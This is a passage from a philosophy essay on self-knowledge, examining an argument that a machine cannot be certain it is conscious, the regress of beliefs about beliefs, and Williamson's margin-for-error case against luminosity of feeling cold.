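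This changes the objection and makes it more plausible. It now implies that an intelligent adult who understands how she might have gone wrong can no longer be certain that she hasn't, but it no longer implies that a child must inspect her own brain before she can be sure that she is awake.

Epistemologists discuss a similar problem under the name "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence about how well a person has judged her other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who has seen someone in person and close up, and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially when they were under stress at the time. It seems she should now doubt her identification. But it is not obvious what would justify her in disregarding what she saw, or whether any general rule determines which evidence should take priority.

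David Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, starts from the idea that doubts of this kind can defeat a person's existing justification for a belief. If she has good reason to think her belief is unjustified, she may no longer be justified in holding it. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, asks what an ideally rational agent should think about her own perfection. He suggests that even a cognitively perfect agent might be uncertain that she is perfect. This supports Reason, because it shows how someone could be incapable of error and still have reason to doubt herself.

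Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues instead that a person can keep her knowledge despite misleading evidence that she has reasoned badly. Keeping her belief may be unreasonable, since the same habit would lead her into error in other cases, but she still knows. If this is right, M could go on knowing that it was conscious after understanding the three-worlds problem, even if a more cautious system would have wavered.

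These philosophers are mostly concerned with evidence that something has gone wrong, or probably has. The eyewitness has read studies of people like her, but M has only a proof that something *could* go wrong. That is a very weak reason for doubt. If it were enough to destroy justification, nobody would be justified in believing anything, since some fault could always have occurred. It might be enough to destroy absolute certainty, which is supposed to leave no room for even a weak reason for doubt. So M could lose its certainty through reflection but keep its knowledge, which is probably the most that Reason's argument can show against a constitutivist.

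Reason would say that M is irrational if it understands the problem and remains certain. According to Closer To Truth, she argued in 2024 that three postulates are jointly inconsistent: that mental states supervene on objectively observable ones, that people are self-aware, and that they are rational. On her account, Chalmers's theory survives only if it requires people to behave irrationally. But this inconsistency is a problem for constitutivists only if being rational includes obeying the bridge. A person may remain sure that she is conscious because she is attending to her experience, while admitting that she cannot certify the process behind her belief. She does not seem to be making a logical mistake.

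### Who else would lose their certainty?

A principle strong enough to defeat constitutivism might also defeat Reason's position. If the bridge applies to her argument, M cannot be certain that physicalism is true, that processes are fallible, or that it has followed the proof correctly. It is then unclear how M could be certain that it isn't certain.

This test is less damaging than it looks. Reason does not claim absolute certainty for her theorem. In a footnote to the 2017 version, she explains that only *self-certainty* must be free of assumptions, and that proving the theorem requires several. M also doesn't need to be certain that the argument works. Someone who isn't sure whether she left the gas on cannot be certain that her house is safe, and M may be in the same position if it isn't sure whether the argument is sound. Closer To Truth quotes Reason as saying that physicalism only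 has to be possible for the argument to apply.

In *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, Christensen defends other views that allow for doubts about themselves, namely theories of rationality on which it is sometimes rational to doubt the theory itself. Critics call such theories self-defeating. He replies that this criticism depends on principles that forbid epistemic akrasia, which is roughly believing something while also believing that one shouldn't, and that there are good reasons to doubt these principles. His reply would help Reason survive the charge of self-defeat, but it would also help constitutivists. If those principles are doubtful, M might reasonably remain sure that it is conscious while suspecting that it has no right to be sure.

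Non-physical minds are a harder test, and Reason exempts them because she holds that only objectively real processes have hidden properties to identify. In 2018 she added that without physicalism, the certainty lemma cannot be used to infer that there is any process X to doubt.

But Reason also predicts that self-certainty leaves a measurable trace in the brain, the energy discrepancy χ. If she is right, whether a person's YES had a non-physical origin is an objective fact that several observers could check with the right equipment. Hardly anyone who is sure of being conscious has been tested for this. If untested people can still be certain, then a person can be certain without being certain of what makes her certain, and the bridge is false. If they cannot, the objection rules out their self-certainty as well as M's.

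Reason's 2016 paper suggests another way out. It defines self-certainty by an infinite series of functions, each of which checks whether the previous one was performed correctly. She combines them into a single function and treats the ability to perform it as a defining feature of consciousness. The functions are abstract, so they take up no time or space. On this account, a conscious mind satisfies the bridge at every level at once. But she rejects the idea that a single *physical* process might perform infinitely many functions together, because M could still ask whether every function in the set had been performed incorrectly. A non-physical mind could ask itself the same question, and she does not explain why the question would be harmless in that case.

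Logic is the hardest case for Reason's argument. In the latest version, she stipulates that M may rely on its ability to use modal logic. She admits that this may seem contrived, but says that otherwise every proposition would be undecidable for M, and she calls the stipulation the conservative choice. But her theorem depends on the gap between logic and the machine that runs it. M's reasoning also happens in its circuits, so when M trusts its logic, it trusts a process that it has not certified.

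She is stricter about other exemptions. Coherentists, for example, suggest that a large set of processes might be reliable together even if none is reliable alone. Reason replies that M would have to adopt coherentism as an extra axiom, and could then ask whether there was any reason to keep it. She says that by definition there would be none. M could ask the same question about classical logic. She acknowledges that people have to judge that classical logic is right for her proof, and that this judgement may be impossible to formalise, but she does not think the problem is serious.

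She may well be right about that. A reasoner that had to certify its logic before using it would face the regress in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, so it has to rely on something unchecked. But then the bridge has at least one exception, and Reason needs a principled basis for denying that consciousness is another. She argues that the laws of logic can be known without investigation, whereas whether M is conscious is an empirical matter. That is true of the laws, but whether M is applying them correctly is also an empirical matter. Descartes was less sure of his arithmetic than of his own thinking, yet Reason allows M to trust its logic while requiring it to check whether it is conscious.

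## Beliefs about beliefs without end

Constitutivists can trace the regress of checking to a premise they reject. There is another regress that seems to follow from constitutivism itself. If believing something brings with it the belief that one believes it, that belief should bring another, and so on. For a woman who sees rain through her window, the first four levels are:

1. She believes that it is raining.
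2. She believes that she believes that it is raining.
3. She believes that she believes that she believes that it is raining.
4. She believes that she believes that she believes that she believes that it is raining.

Level 2 has everyday uses, as when the woman says "I believe it's raining, but check before you leave." Level 3 takes some thought. Jack, who lost his faith without noticing, still believed that he believed in God, and saying "I see myself as a believer" would have expressed a level 3 belief. Most people can count the verbs in a statement of a level 4 belief but can't grasp what it means. Length is only part of the problem, since "Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carla thinks that it is raining" is much easier to follow. Anna could be wrong about Ben, and Ben about Carla, but it is hard to say what would be different about the woman if she reached level 3 and not level 4.

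The regress comes from self-intimation, which leads from each belief up to a belief about it. Infallibility leads down from each level to the one below and stops at the belief about the rain. Baumann holds that anyone who believes that she believes something does believe it, but that she can believe something without believing that she does, so his view doesn't generate the regress. Self-certainty needs only the downward connection, though Shoemaker defended a connection in both directions.

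### Greene's objection and Bilgrami's commitments

Greene (2003), in *Constitutive Theories of Self-Knowledge and the Regress Problem*, argues that constitutive theories lead to a regress, and applies the objection to the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami. On Greene's description of these theories, ascribing a mental state to oneself is a necessary condition for being in it. A regress follows from that description in a few steps:

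1. To believe that it is raining, the woman must ascribe this belief to herself.
2. To ascribe a belief to herself is to have another belief.
3. So she must ascribe that belief to herself too, and so on without end.
4. No finite mind can make infinitely many self-ascriptions.
5. So she does not believe that it is raining.

How serious this regress is depends on the kind of necessary condition involved. Every whole number must have a successor, which causes no difficulty for the number 1. But if people could lend only money that they had already borrowed, nobody could make the first loan. The regress is like the loan example if the woman needs the self-belief *in order to* have the belief about the rain.

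Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, summarises a book he published three years after Greene's paper. He starts from two conditionals, which he also applies to desires:

Transparency: if one believes that p, one believes that one believes that p.

Authority: if one believes that one believes that p, one believes that p.

He then restricts both. "Belief" and "desire", he argues, are each ambiguous between a disposition and a commitment. A smoker's desire for a cigarette can be an urge, which is a disposition, or the view that she ought to have one, which is a commitment. If she had every opportunity to act on a disposition and never did, we would doubt that she had it. But people often fail to live up to their commitments. To have a commitment, she need only be prepared to accept criticism when she notices that she has fallen short of it, and to try to do better.

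Authority holds only for commitments. Bilgrami argues that the evidence that someone is sincere in saying she has a commitment would be the same preparedness that makes her statement true. Transparency holds for commitments because nobody can try to live up to a commitment she doesn't know about. It also holds for dispositions, but only to the extent that they can lead to actions that other people could justifiably resent.

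This last restriction would stop the regress if self-beliefs were dispositions. Someone might resent the woman for saying she believed the ice was safe when she didn't believe it, but hardly anyone will resent an action she bases on a level 4 belief. But Bilgrami also treats beliefs as commitments. In a passage from the book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that nobody can have a commitment without believing that she has it, and that the commitment "presupposes" this second-order belief. If the second-order belief is also a commitment, it presupposes a third-order belief, and the word "presupposes" makes this sound very much like the loans.

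He could reply that the same preparedness is enough for every level. By his own argument about sincerity, whatever makes it true that she is committed also makes it true that she believes she is. One finite set of attitudes would then have infinitely many true descriptions. But the preparedness may not be the same at every level. If a woman believes that it is raining and leaves her umbrella at home, she may be failing to live up to that belief. If she tells a friend that she has no opinion about the weather, she is failing to live up to her belief about what she believes. She could be ready to accept criticism for one failure and not for the other.

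Thomas Baldwin, in the same symposium on the book, offers a better way out, though not for this purpose. He points out that two things cannot constitute each other, at least in the same sense, so only one of the conditionals can be basic. He thinks it is authority, because a person who sincerely avows a belief commits herself to it. Transparency then needs a separate argument, based on what responsible action requires. On this reading, there is no reason for the series to continue beyond the self-knowledge that responsibility requires. Calvin Normore, another commentator, doubts that commitments are transparent at all, because he seems to have some that he undertook but does not acknowledge. If he is right, the series need not even reach level 2.

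### Does the regress apply to Shoemaker?

On Shoemaker's account, a dog can believe that it is raining without having any beliefs about its beliefs. A first-order belief therefore does not require a self-belief, and the regress cannot show that nobody believes anything. At worst, it implies that rational adults have far more beliefs than they seem to have.

This depends on which belief is part of which. If level 2 contains level 1, and level 3 contains level 2, the innermost belief is the one about the rain. On the reversed version, part of what it is for a rational creature to believe something is to believe that it does, so each belief contains a higher-level one, without end. That version faces Greene's objection in its most damaging form. Constitutivists therefore have a reason to prefer the version on which the self-belief contains the first-order belief, which is also the one that supports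 infallibility.

Still, the dog's exemption does not apply to the woman, who is rational and has the concept of belief. Level 3 requires no concept that level 2 doesn't. Shoemaker therefore needs to explain why she does not have infinitely many beliefs about the weather, or why it would not matter if she did.

### Standing beliefs

One explanation is that the higher beliefs are standing beliefs, as the self-belief is in Shoemaker's 2009 account. An occurrent belief is one that a person is actively thinking, and nobody has time to think infinitely many of them, but standing beliefs take up no time. The woman presumably believes that a million and one is more than seven, that a million and two is more than seven, and so on, though she has never considered most of these propositions.

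George's way of answering questions about his beliefs shows how a finite mind could manage this. When asked whether he believes that it is raining, he answers as he would if asked whether it is raining. If asked whether he believes that he believes it, he can apply this rule twice. However many levels of belief the question adds, he can keep applying the rule until he reaches the question about the weather. This one rule gives him an answer at every level, much as the rules of addition give him answers to sums that nobody has done.

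But he would die before the end of a question that contained the phrase a billion times. Does he still have the belief? Marcus, in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, argues that nobody can believe something without knowing that she believes it, and that this knowledge is an ability to act in light of having the belief. He adds that people can have abilities they are temporarily unable to use. For example, Hector is able to ace a logic exam even if he can't do it while bees are swarming around him. Perhaps the woman's trouble with level 4 is also temporary, and she could overcome it with pencil and paper. But pencil and paper would not get her to the billionth level. If she still counts as able to reach it, then people should also count as able to recite every digit of pi.

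For anyone who holds that belief *always* brings a self-belief, this limit is serious. Suppose that each level necessarily brings the next. Then a gap anywhere in the series removes everything below it:

not level 1,000,000,000 → not level 1

The woman would fail to believe that it was raining because a certain sentence was too long for her. Marcus accepts that animals and very young children lack beliefs in the sense he is discussing, but he can hardly say the same of all adults. He would do better to insist that the knowledge is only an ability and involves no further belief to which his argument applies again. Shoemaker has an easier answer, since his connection holds only under certain conditions. When the woman no longer meets them, the series stops and her lower-level beliefs are unaffected.

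### Where the series stops

There is good reason to think she stops meeting them early. *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, a post on the Brains blog, defends a constitutive account limited to people who are rational, cognitively well-functioning and have the relevant concepts. Its author considers someone who bangs an elbow, winces and moans, but does not assent to "I am in pain". We would doubt that this person had the concept of pain. If we had reason to think they did, and they said "I am not in pain", we would doubt their rationality.

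Suppose someone readily agrees that she is in pain and that she believes she is, but looks puzzled when asked whether she believes that she believes it. Nobody would question her sanity or her grasp of the concept of pain. So whatever the example shows about the connection between pain and the belief that one is in pain, it does not support the same connection between that belief and the belief that one has it.

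Shoemaker's own conditions support the same conclusion. In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief*, a self-belief accompanies a belief only if that belief is available to guide reasoning and action. The woman can reason from the premise that she believes it is raining, perhaps to the conclusion that she should warn her friend. But it is hard to think of anything she would do because of a belief at level 3.

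### One realiser for every level

The series could also be endless and still require nothing more of the brain. On the shared-core proposal, the belief about the rain consists of a core, c, and the background facts, a, that let c play its role. The self-belief adds r, the person's rationality, intelligence and concepts. If r is also enough for the next step, the total realisers are:

Level 1: {c, a}

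Level 2: {c, a, r}

Level 3: {c, a, r}

and every higher level is the same as level 3. Her rationality is already there at level 2, so she does not need a second helping of it for level 3. If level 3 does require some further capacity, its realiser will be larger, and the series will stop when her brain has no more capacity to add. In neither case does she need an infinite brain.

Oddly, no one could have the level 2 belief without the level 3 belief, or the reverse, and a functionalist may wonder what makes them two beliefs. This would not trouble Matthew Boyle, who, as Parrott reports, holds that even a belief and the belief that one has it are a single state conceived in two ways. The endless series would then be a series of descriptions of one state, which is no more alarming than the fact that the number 4 is also 5 − 1, 6 − 2, 7 − 3 and so on.

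### Infinitely many functions at once

If one realiser could serve every level of belief, perhaps one could serve every level of certainty. A system would be certain that it was conscious, certain that it was certain, and so on, without running any new process. This goes beyond Shoemaker's account, and ordinary certainty does not seem to work this way. A man can be certain that he locked the door and not know what to say when his wife asks whether he is *absolutely* certain. But if certainty of being conscious did work this way, the system would have certainty at every level, which the regress of checking is supposed to make impossible.

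Reason considers a version of this idea in the 2018 article. She acknowledges that her detailed proof and the certainty lemma implicitly assume a separate process for each function. But she replies that even if one process performed all the functions, M could still ask whether it had performed *every* function incorrectly, which would restart the regress.

The table shows why it is reasonable to ask this about an ordinary process. Each question after the first is about the answer above it.

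| Question | If every function works and M is conscious | If every function fails and M is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Am I conscious? | YES, correctly | YES, wrongly |
| Was that answer correct? | YES, correctly | YES, wrongly |
| Was *that* answer correct? | YES, correctly | YES, wrongly |

Infinitely many checks on a belief are no better than one if each would give the same answer whether the belief was correct or mistaken. An accountant who audits his own books, then audits the audit, will sign every report whether he is honest or a crook. Giving all the checks to one process makes matters worse, if anything, because a single fault can corrupt them all.

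A shared realiser is different because the right-hand column requires M to be in the state that records YES while it is unconscious. If that state includes M's consciousness, the first answer in the column could not occur, and the process cannot have got everything wrong. A system that is certain of being conscious can also answer the question easily, because one correct answer shows that not all of them are wrong, and Reason allows M to use logic. She would object that M cannot be certain even of the first answer, but that is what the regress was meant to prove.

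So her reply begs the question against constitutivists who accept a shared realiser for every level. M can ask whether all its answers are wrong, but this restarts the regress only if M needs a new process to answer and lacks certainty until that process has finished. These constitutivists deny that M needs a new process, and the claim that M must wait for the answer is the bridge premise again. Her reply is much stronger against someone who says only that one process might perform many checks, not that the process includes what it checks.

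Constitutivists can most plausibly answer the regress of levels by saying that the series stops after two or three steps. But then at some level the woman has no further certainty about her certainty, and a shared realiser cannot supply the endless certainty that Reason demands. If the series never stops, she has infinitely many certainties, nearly all about sentences too long for anyone to read. Even these would not include the certainty that her beliefs share a realiser, since none of the sentences is about realisers. It seems better to let the series stop and reject the demand for endless certainty.

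## Gradual change and knowledge of one's own states

Self-knowledge may have limits even if no regress arises. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that someone can feel cold, concentrate hard on whether she feels cold, and still not know that she does. He assumes only that the temperature changes slowly and that knowledge has to be reliable.

Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that she is, meaning that she would know it if she did everything she could to find out. Having hands is not luminous, because someone blind and paralysed might have hands and be unable to find out. Williamson thinks that hardly any conditions are luminous, apart from trivial ones such as existing, although feeling cold and being in pain have seemed luminous to many philosophers.

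### From dawn to noon

Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, tells the story about a Mr Davis, whose flat is cold in the mornings and warms up as the sun comes round. Suppose he wakes at six feeling freezing, sits by the window attending to how cold he feels, and is thoroughly warm by noon. Six hours contain 21,600,000 milliseconds. Let C(i) mean that Davis feels cold at moment i, and K(i) that he knows at moment i that he feels cold. The argument has four premises:

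1. Luminosity: C(i) → K(i), for every moment i.
2. Margin for error: K(i) → C(i + 1), for every moment before noon.
3. C(0): Davis feels cold at dawn.
4. Not C(21,600,000): he does not feel cold at noon.

Davis is cold at moment 0, so by premise 1 he knows it, and by premise 2 he is still cold at moment 1. Then he knows that too, so he is cold at moment 2. After 21.6 million such steps, it follows that he is cold at noon, which contradicts premise 4.

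Berker (2008) points out in *Luminosity Regained* that the steps can be longer than a millisecond, which answers the objection to premise 1 that nobody can make up his mind that quickly. With steps of one second, Davis's morning would last 250 days and the argument would be unchanged. Since premises 3 and 4 just describe the morning, we must reject either premise 1 or premise 2, and Williamson rejects premise 1.

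The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which one grain never makes the difference between a heap and no heap, but premise 2 is weaker than the heap premise. The equivalent of the heap premise would be C(i) → C(i + 1), which leads to absurdity without any mention of knowledge. Premise 2 applies only when Davis *knows* that he is cold, so someone who rejects luminosity can accept it and say that the chain of inferences stops at a moment when Davis is cold without knowing it. Still, as Berker says, people's intuitions about tiny differences make the heap paradox gripping, so premise 2 needs support other than those intuitions.

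### Why knowledge might need a margin for error

The support comes from the idea that knowledge requires reliability. In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan (2013) imagines looking out of her window and seeing a film of rain on a screen that a prankster has put outside. She believes that it is raining, and it is, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same if the rain had just stopped. Her belief fails a requirement that philosophers call safety: someone knows that p only if p is true in every sufficiently similar case in which she believes it.

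Safety makes premise 2 very plausible for facts outside the mind. Suppose Davis believed that the air outdoors was below a certain temperature, and stopped believing it at the exact millisecond the air reached that temperature. The timing would be a fluke. He could easily have gone on believing it for another millisecond and been wrong, so his true belief just before the change would not have been knowledge.

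Williamson thinks the same is true of feelings, because people's powers of discrimination are limited and Davis cannot tell how he feels at one millisecond from how he feels at the next. Srinivasan prefers a more modest claim about human beings. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes it holds a lot of marbles will be disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999. Likewise, if Davis believes at one moment that he feels cold, he will be disposed to believe it a millisecond later. He may stop believing it as soon as he stops feeling cold, but he could easily have kept believing it.

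Srinivasan does not claim that Davis actually goes on believing that he is cold. If believing it at one moment always meant believing it at the next, he would still believe it at noon, and the heap paradox would return. Berker thinks that even Srinivasan's more cautious premise has an absurd consequence. Applied often enough, it implies a possible case in which someone feels as hot as if he were at the centre of the sun but believes that he feels cold. Srinivasan doesn't find this so hard to accept, since prolonged psychological priming, or a philosophical theory that makes the person distrust his own impressions, might explain the belief. Larrauri Pertierra (2024), in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, still sees a risk of the heap paradox in any defence that carries beliefs or dispositions from one case to the next.

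Srinivasan is right that a remote possibility of error would not stop Davis from knowing that he is cold. But a constitutivist will deny that Davis could believe he is cold when he isn't, even if he is only just short of being cold.

### One instance in 21.6 million

Berker measures how cold someone feels in imaginary units called freezons. Davis starts at 50 and ends at −50, while his confidence that he feels cold falls from 1 to 0 in step. Suppose that he feels cold when he is above 30 freezons, that he believes he feels cold when his confidence is above 0.8, and that both fall at a steady rate. The crucial moments are then these:

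| Moment | Time | Freezons | Confidence | Feels cold? | Believes he feels cold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6:00 | 50 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 4,319,999 | a millisecond before 7:12 | 30.000005 | 0.80000005 | yes | yes |
| 4,320,000 | 7:12 | 30 | 0.8 | no | no |
| 21,600,000 | noon | −50 | 0 | no | no |

Weatherson suggests that the two "yes" columns may match because one brain state is both Davis's feeling of cold and his belief that he feels cold. If so, the belief can't outlast the feeling and become false.

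This makes premise 2 false, but only at one step. At every moment before 4,319,999, Davis is still cold at the next moment, so the premise holds. From 7:12 onwards he isn't cold, so he cannot know that he is, and the premise holds trivially. It fails at moment 4,319,999, the last cold moment, when he knows that he is cold but a millisecond later he isn't. The argument needs the premise to hold at every step, so this one failure is enough to block it.

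Weatherson defends this verdict by arguing that knowledge requires the belief itself, and not just its content, to be true in similar cases. Suppose Davis guesses that 193 + 245 = 438. The content of his belief is true in every possible case, but he doesn't know it. Weatherson's explanation is that the part of Davis's brain that holds this belief could easily have held the false belief that the answer was 338. In the case of feeling cold, the content "I feel cold" is false a millisecond later, but by then the belief no longer exists, so the belief is never false.

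Such a shared basis doesn't have to guarantee as much here as it did against Reason. Shoemaker's guarantee had to hold for every possible realiser of a self-belief, even one in an implant, but safety concerns only similar cases. If people like Davis are built as Weatherson describes, the possibility of error in somebody with an implant doesn't undermine Davis's knowledge. Weatherson says that Davis could have been wired differently, and that it is a wide open question whether anyone is wired this way. He also allows Davis a second, more ordinary sort of belief about his feelings, which comes from inner perception, and concedes that Williamson's argument may well work against beliefs of that sort.

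Berker assumes only that someone who has done everything he can to decide whether he feels cold will believe he feels cold only if he does, which is weaker than assuming that feeling and belief share a brain state. This makes people infallible only when they reflect carefully, so it isn't refuted by some of the apparent counterexamples to constitutivism, such as the case of Jack, who took back his claim to believe in God once he had thought about it.

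It remains open whether the restricted claim is true of feeling cold. Berker says Williamson would beg the question by assuming it is false. That seems fair, but the luminist can't simply assume it is true either. Srinivasan adds that many philosophers adopted constitutive accounts because they wanted mental states to be luminous, so the existence of those accounts is not evidence for luminosity. This criticism is less fair to Shoemaker, who argued separately that self-blindness was impossible. But he proposed only overlapping realisers for pain, so if feeling cold is like pain, his account doesn't supply what Berker needs.

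### Almost believing

Williamson anticipated this reply, and his official defence of premise 2 is about confidence rather than belief. By confidence he means how far someone relies on a claim when deciding what to do, not how probable she thinks it is. *Losing confidence in luminosity* (Goldstein and Waxman 2020) adapts one of his examples. Billy knows that a bag contains 99 red balls and one black one. He thinks a ball drawn from it is 99% likely to be red, but he happily pays $1 for a ticket that will win him $1,000 if the ball is black. He is not relying on the ball being red, so his confidence that it is red may be zero.

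At 7:12 Davis stops believing that he feels cold. It is now false that he feels cold, but he is almost exactly as willing to rely on that claim as he was a millisecond earlier. Williamson concludes that Davis's earlier confidence was not reliable enough for knowledge. On this view, someone knows that p only if p is true in every sufficiently similar case in which she is equally or only slightly less confident of it. Srinivasan points out that this requirement is compatible with a perfect match between Davis's feeling and his belief. So if the requirement is correct, a perfect match is not enough to make the feeling luminous.

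There are two ways to resist the argument. Weatherson denies that the description of the morning implies that Davis's confidence carries over. If the belief just is the feeling, it need not persist at all once the feeling has gone. Berker grants that the confidence falls gradually but rejects the requirement. Davis's confidence drops below the level needed for belief at the very moment his feeling drops below the level needed for being cold, and Berker cannot see how Davis could be more reliable than that.

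Srinivasan describes Henry, who watches glasses fill with water and whose confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. He believes that a glass is at least half full exactly when it is. But when the glass is obviously only a fifth full, he is still 20% confident that it is at least half full, and when it is four-fifths full, he is only 80% confident. This makes him a poor judge of glasses, in the same way that Davis in the table is a poor judge of cold.

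This refutes the idea that Davis's confidence is perfectly reliable, but Berker has another example that doesn't depend on that idea. In it, someone's confidence stays close to 1 until just before the feeling ends, then falls steeply but continuously. Physical systems rarely change instantly. A warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot takes a little time to change colour, and nobody calls it unreliable for that.

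Srinivasan's best case on the other side concerns Mirra, who looks at two rows of what seem to be barns. The front row is real, and she is 70% confident that it is a row of barns, which is just enough for belief. The back row is fake, and she is 69% confident that it is a row of barns. She has no false belief, yet it seems odd to say that she knows the front row is a row of barns.

I expect most people to agree about Mirra, but it is less clear that the verdict applies to Davis. A fake barn is nowhere near being a barn, so 69% confidence that it is one is far too high. At 7:12 Davis is as close to feeling cold as anyone can be without feeling cold, so confidence just short of belief seems sensible. Stewart Cohen makes much the same point, noting that a moment earlier Davis only just felt cold and only just believed that he did.

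Even if Srinivasan is right, Davis loses little knowledge. If a drop of up to 0.01 counts as slight and the cases are similar enough, he knows that he is cold for more than an hour and fails to know it only during the last 3 minutes and 36 seconds before 7:12.

Goldstein and Waxman think both sides have been arguing about the wrong principle. They define a person's confidence in p as the objective chance that she relies on p in nearby situations. On this definition, they argue, Williamson's requirement fails in many cases, but luminosity also fails, because knowledge needs high confidence and someone who is only just cold may not have it. This argument is harder for constitutivists to answer because it doesn't use a safety principle they could reject. They would have to show that a person's confidence stays high right up to the point where she stops being cold, and a shared basis for feeling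 and belief doesn't obviously ensure that.

### Other ways to keep a feeling luminous

In *Luminosity Guaranteed*, Barz grants Williamson's requirement about confidence and tries to meet it with Chalmers's direct phenomenal concepts, which contain the experiences they refer to. At the last cold moment, Davis can think "I am having *this* feeling", where the feeling itself is part of the thought. A millisecond later that feeling has gone, so he can't have the corresponding thought about his new situation or be nearly confident of it, and his confidence is therefore never misplaced.

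Barz worries that Davis's thought may be correct but empty. Someone who lays a hand on top of his head and says "I am this tall" is right, but has not learned his height. Barz replies that nobody can have an experience without some idea of what it is like, so Davis's thought is not empty. That may be so, but Davis was trying to decide whether he felt *cold*, and the thought that Barz protects doesn't settle that question. Similarly, a belief about *this* quality could be safe while the belief that it was pain was not.

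Srinivasan describes another retreat, in which a luminist says that feeling cold is just believing, perhaps after some thought, that one feels cold. The belief would then have no underlying feeling to track, and examples about barns and glasses would be irrelevant. But self-knowledge would also be unlike other knowledge. She thinks that luminists who say this have in one sense already conceded Williamson's main point, that ordinary knowledge, the kind that takes some cognitive achievement, is never luminous.

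Beliefs may be better candidates than feelings. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) calls a state bright if anyone who is in it is in a position to *believe* that she is. It argues that the margin-for-error argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge but does not straightforwardly extend to belief. Srinivasan's reply suggests a reason. If someone believes a thing when her confidence in it is high enough, then her confidence is part of what the belief consists in, whereas it is only a guide to whether she feels cold. The article combines this idea with independent views about how people form beliefs about their own beliefs. One such view might be Byrne's, on which a person moves directly from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining", relying on the same confidence at both steps. This also fits Shoemaker's theory, which has always been strongest for beliefs.

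### Away from the line

Luminosity is related to self-intimation, but ruling out a false "yes" requires infallibility. In *Privileged access without luminosity*, Merlo argues that one can accept Williamson's conclusion and still hold that people's beliefs about their own mental states are mostly or even always right. For example, if Williamson's requirement about confidence is correct, a shared basis could guarantee that Davis's belief at the last cold moment is true, yet the belief would still not be knowledge.

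Davis might still be justified in believing that he feels cold. Berker calls a condition lustrous if anyone who is in it is in a position to believe with justification that she is. Williamson's argument doesn't carry over to lustrous conditions, because justified beliefs can be false. For example, a man may have good reason to think his book is on his desk when a burglar has just taken it. Similarly, Davis could still be justified in believing that he feels cold a few milliseconds after he has stopped feeling cold, so a false belief in a nearby case doesn't count against his justification in the way it may count against his knowledge. But this justification falls well short of certainty, because he could have it even if his belief were false.

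The belief that one is conscious is more secure than the belief that one feels cold. A series like Davis's would have to lead from consciousness to unconsciousness, as when someone goes under an anaesthetic. The argument then requires the person to be almost as confident that she is conscious in the first unconscious millisecond as in the last conscious one. Perhaps a little confidence could remain in an unconscious brain if confidence is a readiness to rely on something, but none could if it is part of her conscious thinking.

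In either case, the problem would arise only in the last moments before she lost consciousness. A woman who is wide awake and asks herself whether she is conscious is far from that boundary, and Williamson's argument gives her no reason to think that she doesn't know the answer. Reason's argument applies even when she is fully alert, because it requires her to rule out every alternative case, however little it resembles her own.
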